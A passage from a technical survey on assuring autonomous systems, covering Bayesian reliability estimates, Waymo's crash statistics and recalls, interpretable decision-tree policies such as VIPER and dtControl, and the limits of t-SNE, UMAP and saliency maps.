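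Conservative Bayesian inference combines the operating record with what engineers knew about the system beforehand, and it is the source of Bloomfield and Rushby's estimate that *n* failure-free hours can support confidence in about 10*n* more. It starts from a probability *p* that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have some, its failure rate *λ* is unknown. A high rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low one would cause few in future, so the worst case lies somewhere in between. The method finds this worst case instead of guessing *λ*. After *n* hours without failure, the chance of a failure in the next *m* hours is at most the largest value, over all *λ*, of

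(1 − *p*)(e^(−*λn*) − e^(−*λ*(*n*+*m*))) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−*λn*)).

With *p* = 0.95, this limit is 1.3 per cent for the next *n* hours and 3.6 per cent for the next 10*n*. With *p* = 0.5, the same failure-free record gives limits of 17 and 40 per cent. Much of the confidence therefore comes from *p*, since at *p* = 0.95 the chance of a failure was already no more than 5 per cent before testing began.

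Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to build confidence in stages. An aircraft system may need a billion safe hours over its lifetime but only 100,000 in its first year, when few copies are flying. About 10,000 hours of testing can support that first year, and each year of service then supports the next.

They doubt that systems built with machine learning qualify for this treatment, because *p* has to rest on reasons why the design is safe, and training doesn't provide such reasons. A researcher who helped rework Kalra and Paddock's problem using Bayesian methods is more willing to use prior evidence. The researcher's mailing-list message, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. It also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on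 confidence before it. For road deaths, *p* would have to be the probability that the death rate meets some low target, since other drivers can hit even a faultless car.

### The crash record of driverless cars

Waymo, a robotaxi company, regularly publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which they thought impossible to drive before release.

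Waymo compares its cars with everyone driving passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. The data on these drivers come from police crash reports and official mileage estimates, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which its car made contact while driving, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
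|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The evidence is strongest for injury crashes overall. The published figures imply about 183, where the benchmark predicts about 1,024. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is about 79 to 85 per cent. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures imply only three against 58 expected, so the interval is wider, at about 85 to 99 per cent.

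Serious crashes are fewer still in single cities. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction for Atlanta, but human drivers covering the same 8.6 million miles would be expected to have only about two such crashes, and would have none about 15 per cent of the time.

The advantage also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 expected. It had 7 with pedestrians (93 expected) and 9 with cyclists (65 expected). The difference was proportionally much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against 13 expected, but this difference is not statistically significant.

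Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles to detect a difference. Deciding which deaths should count can also be hard. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). A rule that ignores fault counts this death against Waymo, although the death is weak evidence of how well the Waymo was driving.

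Waymo carries out this analysis itself and has an interest in the result. But the methods come from papers in peer-reviewed journals, the company has to report the underlying crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Some choices in the analysis affect the result. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be large, at about 74 per cent instead of 82.

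### Faults that the crash rates missed

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would then set off again while the bus's stop arm was still out. The feature for making way for buses predated the release but had not previously caused this behaviour.

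NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo because of media reports, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025). *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, notes that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by late November. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and updated their software. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so the fault added nothing to the crash rate.

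The problem continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes a case from January 2026. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether there was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers were not a demanding standard here. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began to examine in November 2026 whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update.

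Waymo's software also had faults on freeways, which the company's crash comparison could not have shown because it covers only surface streets. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis whose software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

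California banned Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It recalled them again the same day because they did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

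A fleet can have far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers and still have a dangerous fault in a particular situation. Field data can help reveal such faults. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known school-bus event on 22 September 2025, within days of the new software's wide release. Violations and near misses can expose a fault long before it injures anyone, so a useful operating record has to include them as well as crashes.

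### Do software updates reset the record?

The calculation of 275 million miles assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many software releases. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists updates after release among the things that make such systems harder to assure. On the strictest view, the mileage count restarts with every release, and no release would stay in service long enough to reach 275 million miles.

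Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, even from different manufacturers, to measure its overall effect. Splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. Waymo relies on a separate approval process to decide whether each new release is safe.

Pooled data show how the fleet has performed so far, but they can hide a bad release. Suppose one release accounts for 3 million of the 271.3 million miles and doubles the injury rate. The pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.68 per million miles. The release would have about 4 injury crashes instead of 2, but even with an unchanged injury rate, 4 or more would occur by chance about 14 per cent of the time.

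The old version's record is still relevant if engineers have good reason to think the new version is at least as safe. The school-bus fault shows why this is hard to establish. A change to one part of the software altered the effect of a feature that had worked acceptably before.

### New cities, other benchmarks and rare events

*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in 13 areas by November 2026, but the published comparison covers only five. None of the five gets much snow, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about driving in snow. As with the failure detectors described earlier, good results in familiar conditions may not carry over to new ones.

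Waymo's results give some support for extending its record to new cities. In all five cities, it had fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, from 65 per cent fewer in Los Angeles to 90 per cent fewer in San Francisco. However, Waymo's own rate varied only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the benchmark varied from 1.95 to 6.71. The percentage reduction in a new city may therefore depend more on how often people crash there, and how fully the police record those crashes, than on how well the robotaxis drive. Waymo's adjustment for location also doesn't account for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

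Critics can also object to the human benchmark because it includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public will expect driverless cars to be at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Showing that for deaths would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death.

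Rare events are hardest to judge when cars share the same software, because one fault can affect many cars at once. In one of the incidents behind California's ban, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure. Kalra and Paddock's formula treats each mile as independent, so if failures cluster, a record with no failures is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Data on deaths is scarce, so Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about how the software handles the human mistakes that kill people now, but they don't show how often it will make fatal mistakes of its own.

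## Models that people can read

Waymo's school-bus fault became known only after its cars had driven past stopped buses. Interpretable models are attractive mainly because engineers can read the rule a system follows and may find such a fault before release.

### What makes a model readable

A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Suppose training has given the delivery robot this tree for junctions:

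- Is the light green?
  - Yes. Is the nearest car more than four seconds away?
    - Yes: cross.
    - No: wait.
  - No. Has the robot waited more than 90 seconds?
    - Yes: cross.
    - No: wait.

The tree has seven nodes: three questions and four actions, called leaves. Anyone who follows each path will see that after 90 seconds at a red light, the robot crosses without checking for cars. Perhaps the only lights that stayed red that long in training were broken ones on empty roads, so crossing did no harm. If so, test trips on similar streets would not reveal the fault. The tree also has no action for calling the operator, although the robot can do so. An engineer can fix both problems by changing "cross" under the red light to "call the operator".

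The same policy can also be written as a decision table, with a row for each combination of answers, or as a rule list, a series of if-then rules that apply in order: if the light is green and the nearest car is more than four seconds away, cross; otherwise, if the light is red and the robot has waited more than 90 seconds, cross; otherwise, wait. A policy can also be a short computer program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for readable programs that drove in a similar way. Some of these programs drove more smoothly than the network and coped better with unfamiliar conditions.

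Even a decision tree can be hard to read. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) separate the effort of working out one decision by hand from the effort of reading the whole policy. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten questions per decision, but it has 1,024 paths to read. They converted policies into plain Python code, then used running time to estimate the effort per decision and file size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees ran faster than neural networks, but small networks sometimes had smaller files.

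Neither measure assesses whether a reader can understand the contents. One of their policies, for driving an underpowered car up a hill, compares three weighted sums of the car's position and speed. It takes only a few lines, but a weight of −30.83 on speed doesn't help most people understand why the car reaches the top.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that a less accurate program, whose rules were readable, learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

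Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. They instead chose logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each patient. It had also learned to treat asthma as lowering risk, but they could fix this by changing one weight.

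Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each. They used an additive model with pairwise terms:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death and *β*₀ sets the average risk. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how many points a single feature adds or subtracts. The age curve, for example, rises from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to 0.35 for those over 85. That difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8 if nothing else changes. Each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features and is drawn as a coloured map. In one of the model's ten maps, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients.

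This model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor can delete or redraw that curve. It predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain too, probably because they also got faster or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, the rule-learning program of the 1990s had missed the chest-pain pattern, although the neural network had probably learned it. A readable model trained on the same data can therefore warn of faults in a neural network, but it can't list them all.

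The delivery robot could have the same kind of fault. Suppose operators always take over near schools, so the records show few incidents there. A model trained on those records would rate streets near schools as safe, and testing it on other records from the same fleet would appear to confirm this. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that whether such a model is correct depends on its use. The pneumonia model suits an insurer that wants to predict deaths under existing care, but it needs repair before it is used to guide treatment.

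The pneumonia case is weaker evidence that people can find and fix faults by reading the policy of an autonomous system. Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they already knew about asthma, but few people have firm expectations about how far a robot should bend its knee. The pneumonia model also used named medical features, while a robot starts with camera images. A decision tree can use the distance to the nearest car only if other software, usually a neural network, has found the car. A robot's policy is also harder to repair. Deleting the asthma curve leaves the rest of the pneumonia model unchanged, but changing one leaf of a robot's policy changes the situations the robot meets next, so engineers have to check the whole policy again.

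### Extracting a tree from a network

Decision trees are hard to train directly on control tasks. Policy extraction instead trains a neural network first and then fits a tree that imitates it. The standard method is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works as follows:

1. Train a network to do the task well. For each state *s* and action *a*, it must also provide *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected future reward for taking *a* and then following the network's policy.
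2. Run the network and record the states it reaches and the actions it chooses.
3. Weight each state by *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *V*(*s*) is the expected reward under the network's policy and the minimum is over all actions. This is the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state.
4. Draw a new set of examples in which states with high weights appear more often, and fit a tree to it.
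5. Let the tree control the system, record the states it reaches, and label each one with the action the network would have chosen. Add these to the data and repeat from step 3.
6. Keep the tree that performs best, and verify it.

Suppose the delivery robot is on an empty pavement, where moving on is worth 40 points and stopping is worth 39, so the weight is 1. At a junction with a car approaching, waiting is worth 38 points and crossing is worth −960, so the weight is 998. Training the tree therefore puts much more emphasis on getting the junction right. Step 5 is necessary because a tree makes mistakes that its network does not, and these lead to states that the network never reached in its own runs.

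Plain imitation counts every disagreement with the network equally. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which a policy that disagrees with the network in a single state earns nothing, while one that disagrees almost everywhere earns nearly the maximum. VIPER's weights also make the trees smaller. Its tree needed 769 nodes to play Pong perfectly, compared with 7,967 for the same kind of imitation without weights.

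| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Property verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, in a simplified model |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The player never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Small changes to the state don't change the action, at five states |
| Simulated running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

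The simplified Pong tree scored perfectly in tests but failed its first verification. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose badly and added a question at the top of the tree that led to a safer action in that region. The verifier then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not fail on this example, so extraction had probably introduced the fault. A proof about an extracted tree therefore applies only if the tree itself controls the machine.

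Trees are also quicker to verify. The check on Atari Pong took about three seconds per state for the tree. For a network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the five states and had not finished after an hour on the fifth.

### Harder control tasks

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER for verification, and software can check trees that are much too large for people to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER for this and offers smaller tree programs that people can edit. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) looks for better trees of a given size. It shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best balance of size and performance, but its method becomes impractical when a tree asks more than three questions per decision. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents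 acting together.

Readable policies still do much worse than networks on harder tasks. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves from trained networks. On most simple control tasks, the trees came close to the networks, and on one version of a spacecraft-landing task, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. But the tree scored 5,023 on the half-cheetah task, where the network scored 8,898, and 1,815 on a simulated two-legged walker, where the network scored 3,917.

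The share of a network's score that a tree keeps depends partly on how good the network was. VIPER's half-cheetah tree kept 96 per cent of its network's score, compared with 56 per cent for the 2026 tree, but VIPER's network scored less than half as much as the 2026 network. The 2026 tree scored higher in absolute terms with about a fifth as many leaves, although the two versions of the task may differ.

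Ringer and Tokic then pruned their trees. Their best method removes the nodes that the policy visits least and restores them if the average reward falls too far. On another version of the landing task, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90 per cent of the network's reward and one with 32 leaves earned 78 per cent. The decline was uneven, as a tree with 126 leaves earned only 62 per cent, and scores varied widely between runs.

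This kind of pruning could be dangerous for a delivery robot. The robot might use a branch for responding to an approaching ambulance only once in several thousand trips. If the test runs include no ambulances, removing that branch doesn't change the average reward.

### Trees from verified controllers

When engineers have a mathematical model of the task, they can start from a controller that software has already verified. Such a controller is often a table that lists an action for each of thousands or millions of states. *dtControl* (2020) describes a tool that turns these tables into decision trees while keeping their guarantees. Its method for producing very small trees applied to eight case studies, and in five of them the tree had fewer than ten questions.

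*dtControl 2.0* (2021) warns that the conversion needs care when several actions are equally good. Suppose the delivery robot can reach a customer from either of two street corners, and can also walk from one corner to the other. From each corner, it can eventually arrive whether it goes directly or by way of the other corner. But a tree that picks "go to the other corner" at both would send the robot back and forth forever.

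*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026), the latest version, also shrinks trees by giving up a little performance. The user sets a limit, *ε*, on how far the tree's result may fall below the best possible one, and a model checker confirms that the finished tree stays within it. In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and one move in ten slides it south instead. The previous tool's tree had 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that don't affect the result cut it to 21, and allowing the probability of success to fall by up to 0.001 cut it to five. Under the five-node tree, the robot moves up to the top edge, then right as far as the side, then down.

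The tool produced trees of at most 15 nodes for 15 of the 38 benchmark tasks with no loss allowed, and for 30 with *ε* = 0.01. At that setting, 18 of the trees had a single node. Many of these tasks needed hardly any decisions. In one, the previous tool had used 171,373 nodes to describe choices that were all equally good. Knowing this about a task is useful, but it doesn't show that difficult policies have short descriptions.

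A small *ε* can also matter a lot for safety. If the best controller completes 99 per cent of trips without a collision, a tree within 0.01 of it may complete only 98 per cent, doubling the number of collisions.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an unreadable model produced after the fact. Rudin argues that such an account must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, it could replace the model. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, users can't tell which cases are in the other 10 per cent. Rudin also argues that when the data have meaningful features, readable models are not usually less accurate. In one of her examples,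 a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

Israelsen's 2017 survey gives practical reasons to explain complex models rather than build readable ones. Making a model readable often takes expert work on each new task. For example, the survey describes a neural network that shows which of a patient's past visits led to a diagnosis, but which an expert would have to rebuild for a different kind of problem. The survey finds more promise in methods that pair a simple account of a model's overall behaviour with detailed accounts of particular cases, partly because some of these methods work with any classifier.

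VIPER partly answers the practical objection, since the same procedure worked on several tasks. But someone still has to provide meaningful inputs. The Atari Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle rather than screen pixels. VIPER avoids Rudin's objection only when the tree replaces the network. If the network stays in control and the tree is only used to explain it, the explanation is post hoc and can be wrong in the way she describes.

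The evidence from medical records supports Rudin. In Caruana and colleagues' tests on pneumonia data, the additive model with pairwise terms reached a ROC-AUC of 0.858 (1 is perfect), while two methods that are hard to read reached 0.846 and 0.849. In predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it scored 0.7833, almost the same as the best hard-to-read method, which scored 0.7835. But the tests did not include a modern neural network. The readmission model also had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues explained its predictions one patient at a time instead of reading the whole model.

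Results are more mixed on control tasks. Kohler and colleagues compared about 40,000 policies extracted from networks and found that no type was best on every task. A small neural network best balanced reward and readability on a landing task, while a tree did so on Pong. None of their policies could solve Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 numbers in each state. The size of the state was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be.

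Researchers sometimes disagree about what counts as readable. In 2022, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin proved that a small tree can solve a certain kind of maze perfectly, and concluded that a readable model need not perform worse on such mazes. Kohler and colleagues reply that the proof does not show that people can read such trees, whose questions combine several variables.

How much performance a policy loses by being readable therefore depends on the task. The loss seems to be small when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful quantities, and large when the policy must coordinate many joints or track many objects. Researchers are further from building readable policies that work directly from camera images, so a delivery robot with a readable policy would still depend on an unreadable vision system.

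### Networks trained to be readable

Some researchers try to make the neural network itself easier to read. One approach forces the network to pass its information through a layer of named concepts, such as the distance between two objects, before it chooses an action. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues used this approach in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) and found that an agent playing Pong was following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The paddle and the ball usually move together, so the agent's score had not revealed the problem. The researchers could correct it once they knew about it.

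Naming concepts in advance is impractical for a language model, which deals with almost any subject. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the connections between neurons to zero. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed all of the model except the parts needed for that task, which form a circuit.

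One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. In the circuit for this, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two kinds. A later step copies the opening mark's kind to the end of the text. The researchers could follow the whole process and tested their account of it by removing connections. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

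Here too, removing more connections from a model of a given size made its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improved both, but they need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability. The circuits also explain only how models do narrow tasks. Even a complete account of how a model closes quotation marks would not help an engineer predict what a software agent will do with a company's files.

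## Visualising what a system has learned and what it is doing

Visualisation turns the numbers inside an unreadable network, such as the delivery robot's vision system, into pictures that a person can inspect. Some pictures show how the network arranges its data, or what one part of it responds to. Others mark the parts of an input that influenced a single decision, such as the pixels behind a decision to cross. Operators mostly need to see where the robot plans to go and how certain it is. Any of these pictures can be wrong even if it looks convincing.

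### How t-SNE and UMAP flatten data

A vision network may describe each camera image by a thousand internal features, which makes the image a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Dimensionality reduction places such points on a flat page. The best-known method is t-SNE, and Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, describe how it works:

1. For each point *i*, t-SNE gives every other point *j* a weight based on the distance *d*ᵢⱼ between them: exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2*σ*ᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2*σ*ᵢ²), where the sum covers all points except *i*.
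2. It adjusts *σ*ᵢ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity.
3. It averages the weight from *i* to *j* with the weight from *j* to *i*, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives one affinity, *P*ᵢⱼ, for each pair.
4. It places the points on the page and computes affinities *Q*ᵢⱼ there, in proportion to 1 / (1 + squared distance on the page).
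5. It moves the points to reduce Σ *P*ᵢⱼ log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *Q*ᵢⱼ).

The sum in step 5 rises sharply if close neighbours end up far apart, but only a little if distant points end up close together. The plot therefore preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances.

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced UMAP as a faster alternative. It links each point to its *k* nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones, then pulls linked points together on the page and pushes randomly chosen others apart. A small *k* brings out fine detail but can also create patterns from noise, as McInnes and colleagues showed with random points that filled a cube evenly. Another setting controls how tightly points can pack together, so the density of a cluster on the page is partly the user's choice.

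### When clusters and distances mislead

Linderman and Steinerberger (*Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, 2017) proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. But Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE plot can't show how well separated those clusters were.

This happens because adding the same constant to every squared distance in step 1 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose points are 1 unit apart within each of two groups and 3 units apart between them, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to each gives distances of about 31.64 and 31.76. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots as before. Bergam and colleagues did this with real measurements of 2,638 cells and got a nearly identical picture from data with hardly any separation.

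Small changes to the data can also have large effects on the plot. Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the mean of data with two clear clusters, and the clusters vanished from the plot. In many dimensions, the mean can be closer to almost every point than those points are to one another, so it becomes a near neighbour of them all.

Outliers matter for assurance because a robot may fail on an unfamiliar camera image. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) rate both methods as suitable for finding outliers, partly because people in an earlier user study found them more accurately with these plots than with others. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from the rest, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. A point that stands out in a plot is worth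 investigating, but engineers should look for outliers by measuring distances in the original data.

Jeon and colleagues also rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding neighbours and clusters, but not for comparing distances, densities or the separation between labelled classes. Principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, is better for those comparisons. Published warnings about misusing t-SNE and UMAP seem to have had little effect. Of the 136 visual-analytics papers that Jeon and colleagues reviewed, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often for unsuitable tasks, and 44 per cent gave no reason for their choice of method.

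### The "failure zone"

*SAFE* used t-SNE to plot robot features and called the region where failing runs gathered the "failure zone". The plot led to the paper's failure detector, but it was weak evidence by itself because t-SNE tends to exaggerate the separation between classes.

The detector's results on new tasks were better evidence than the plot, because the detector used the original features. For the model in the plot, measuring distances to stored examples in the full feature space worked about as well, so the pattern was not an artefact of t-SNE. On another robot model, the distance methods scored only 55 to 69, where 50 is guessing, so the zone was much less distinct there. The first model's plot could not have shown this.

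The tests don't establish what the zone represents. For example, if failed runs last longer than successful ones, a detector could do well on new tasks partly by recognising features that appear late in a run.

### How a saliency map is computed

A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an input influenced a model's output. The simplest kind uses gradients. If *S*(*x*) is the robot's score for "cross" when it sees image *x*, the map gives each pixel the value ∂*S*/∂*x*, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel.

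Masking instead covers or blurs one part of the image at a time and runs the network again. Suppose the score for "cross" is 2.0, but falls to 0.4 when a grey patch covers the traffic light and to 1.9 when the patch covers the shadow of a lamp-post. The map then shows the size of each drop, 1.6 for the light and 0.1 for the shadow.

The two methods can disagree because a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change in the input. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness *b* of the green light increases from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *b* = 2, the gradient is zero, although removing the light would reduce the score to zero. The integrated gradients method averages the slope between a baseline and the actual input. With a baseline of *b* = 0, the average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in brightness, 2, gives 1, the light's full effect.

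But someone has to choose the baseline, and the network may respond to a black or grey patch as a feature in its own right. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice also affects tests that score a map by removing the pixels it marks. It proposes generating, for each network, a baseline image that makes the input to the last layer zero.

*Interpretability techniques*, Ward's guidance from a University of York programme on assuring autonomy, advises engineers to ask whether an explanation is faithful to the system's own process. Engineers can test a map by changing the process, since a map that stays the same can't be faithful.

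### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a useful saliency map should change. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

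Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to produce a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

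Integrated gradients gave a less clear result. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for or against the answer, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several more layers had been randomised. This method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so features of the image appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned. A person who judged the map by eye could easily think it came from a working network.

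*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the earlier criticism of guided backpropagation. When tested on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the modified tests. The result of a randomisation test therefore depends partly on the task. Both papers agree, however, that a map that doesn't depend on the model is useless for debugging it.

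Later researchers extended these checks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts them to networks that locate objects, the kind a robot needs to find cars. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with built-in maps, and these maps changed greatly when the classifier's weights were random. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses a stricter test, called infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the change in a network's output when the input changes. One version of the paper's method did particularly well.

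Randomisation tests can rule out a bad map but can't establish that a map is right. A program that turned each network's weights into meaningless speckles would pass these tests, because new weights would produce new speckles.

### Changing the marked objects

A saliency map, which marks the pixels that affect a decision, may be correct and still lead people to the wrong explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used these maps to explain agents trained by trial and error. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers, and only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

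Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own in Atari games, using software that let them change the game's state as well as its picture. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a well-known claim is that trained agents learn to aim the ball through a tunnel in the wall. The map was bright around the tunnel. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, so it depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

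In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the map often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. When the researchers froze the score, reset it, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers, the agent did worse, so its play depended on the score, as the map suggested. But the maps looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so they showed little about how it used the score.

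The third explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed brighter on the map when they were close. Measurements from 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies had almost no effect.

These experiments show that a plausible interpretation of a saliency map can fail a simple test. They don't establish how often saliency maps mislead people, because they cover only two games and agents trained in one way.

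### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Feature visualisation aims to show what a unit in a network, such as a single neuron, responds to in general. Software starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the unit's output. For a unit that detects feathers, the result may be a dense pattern of feather-like shapes.

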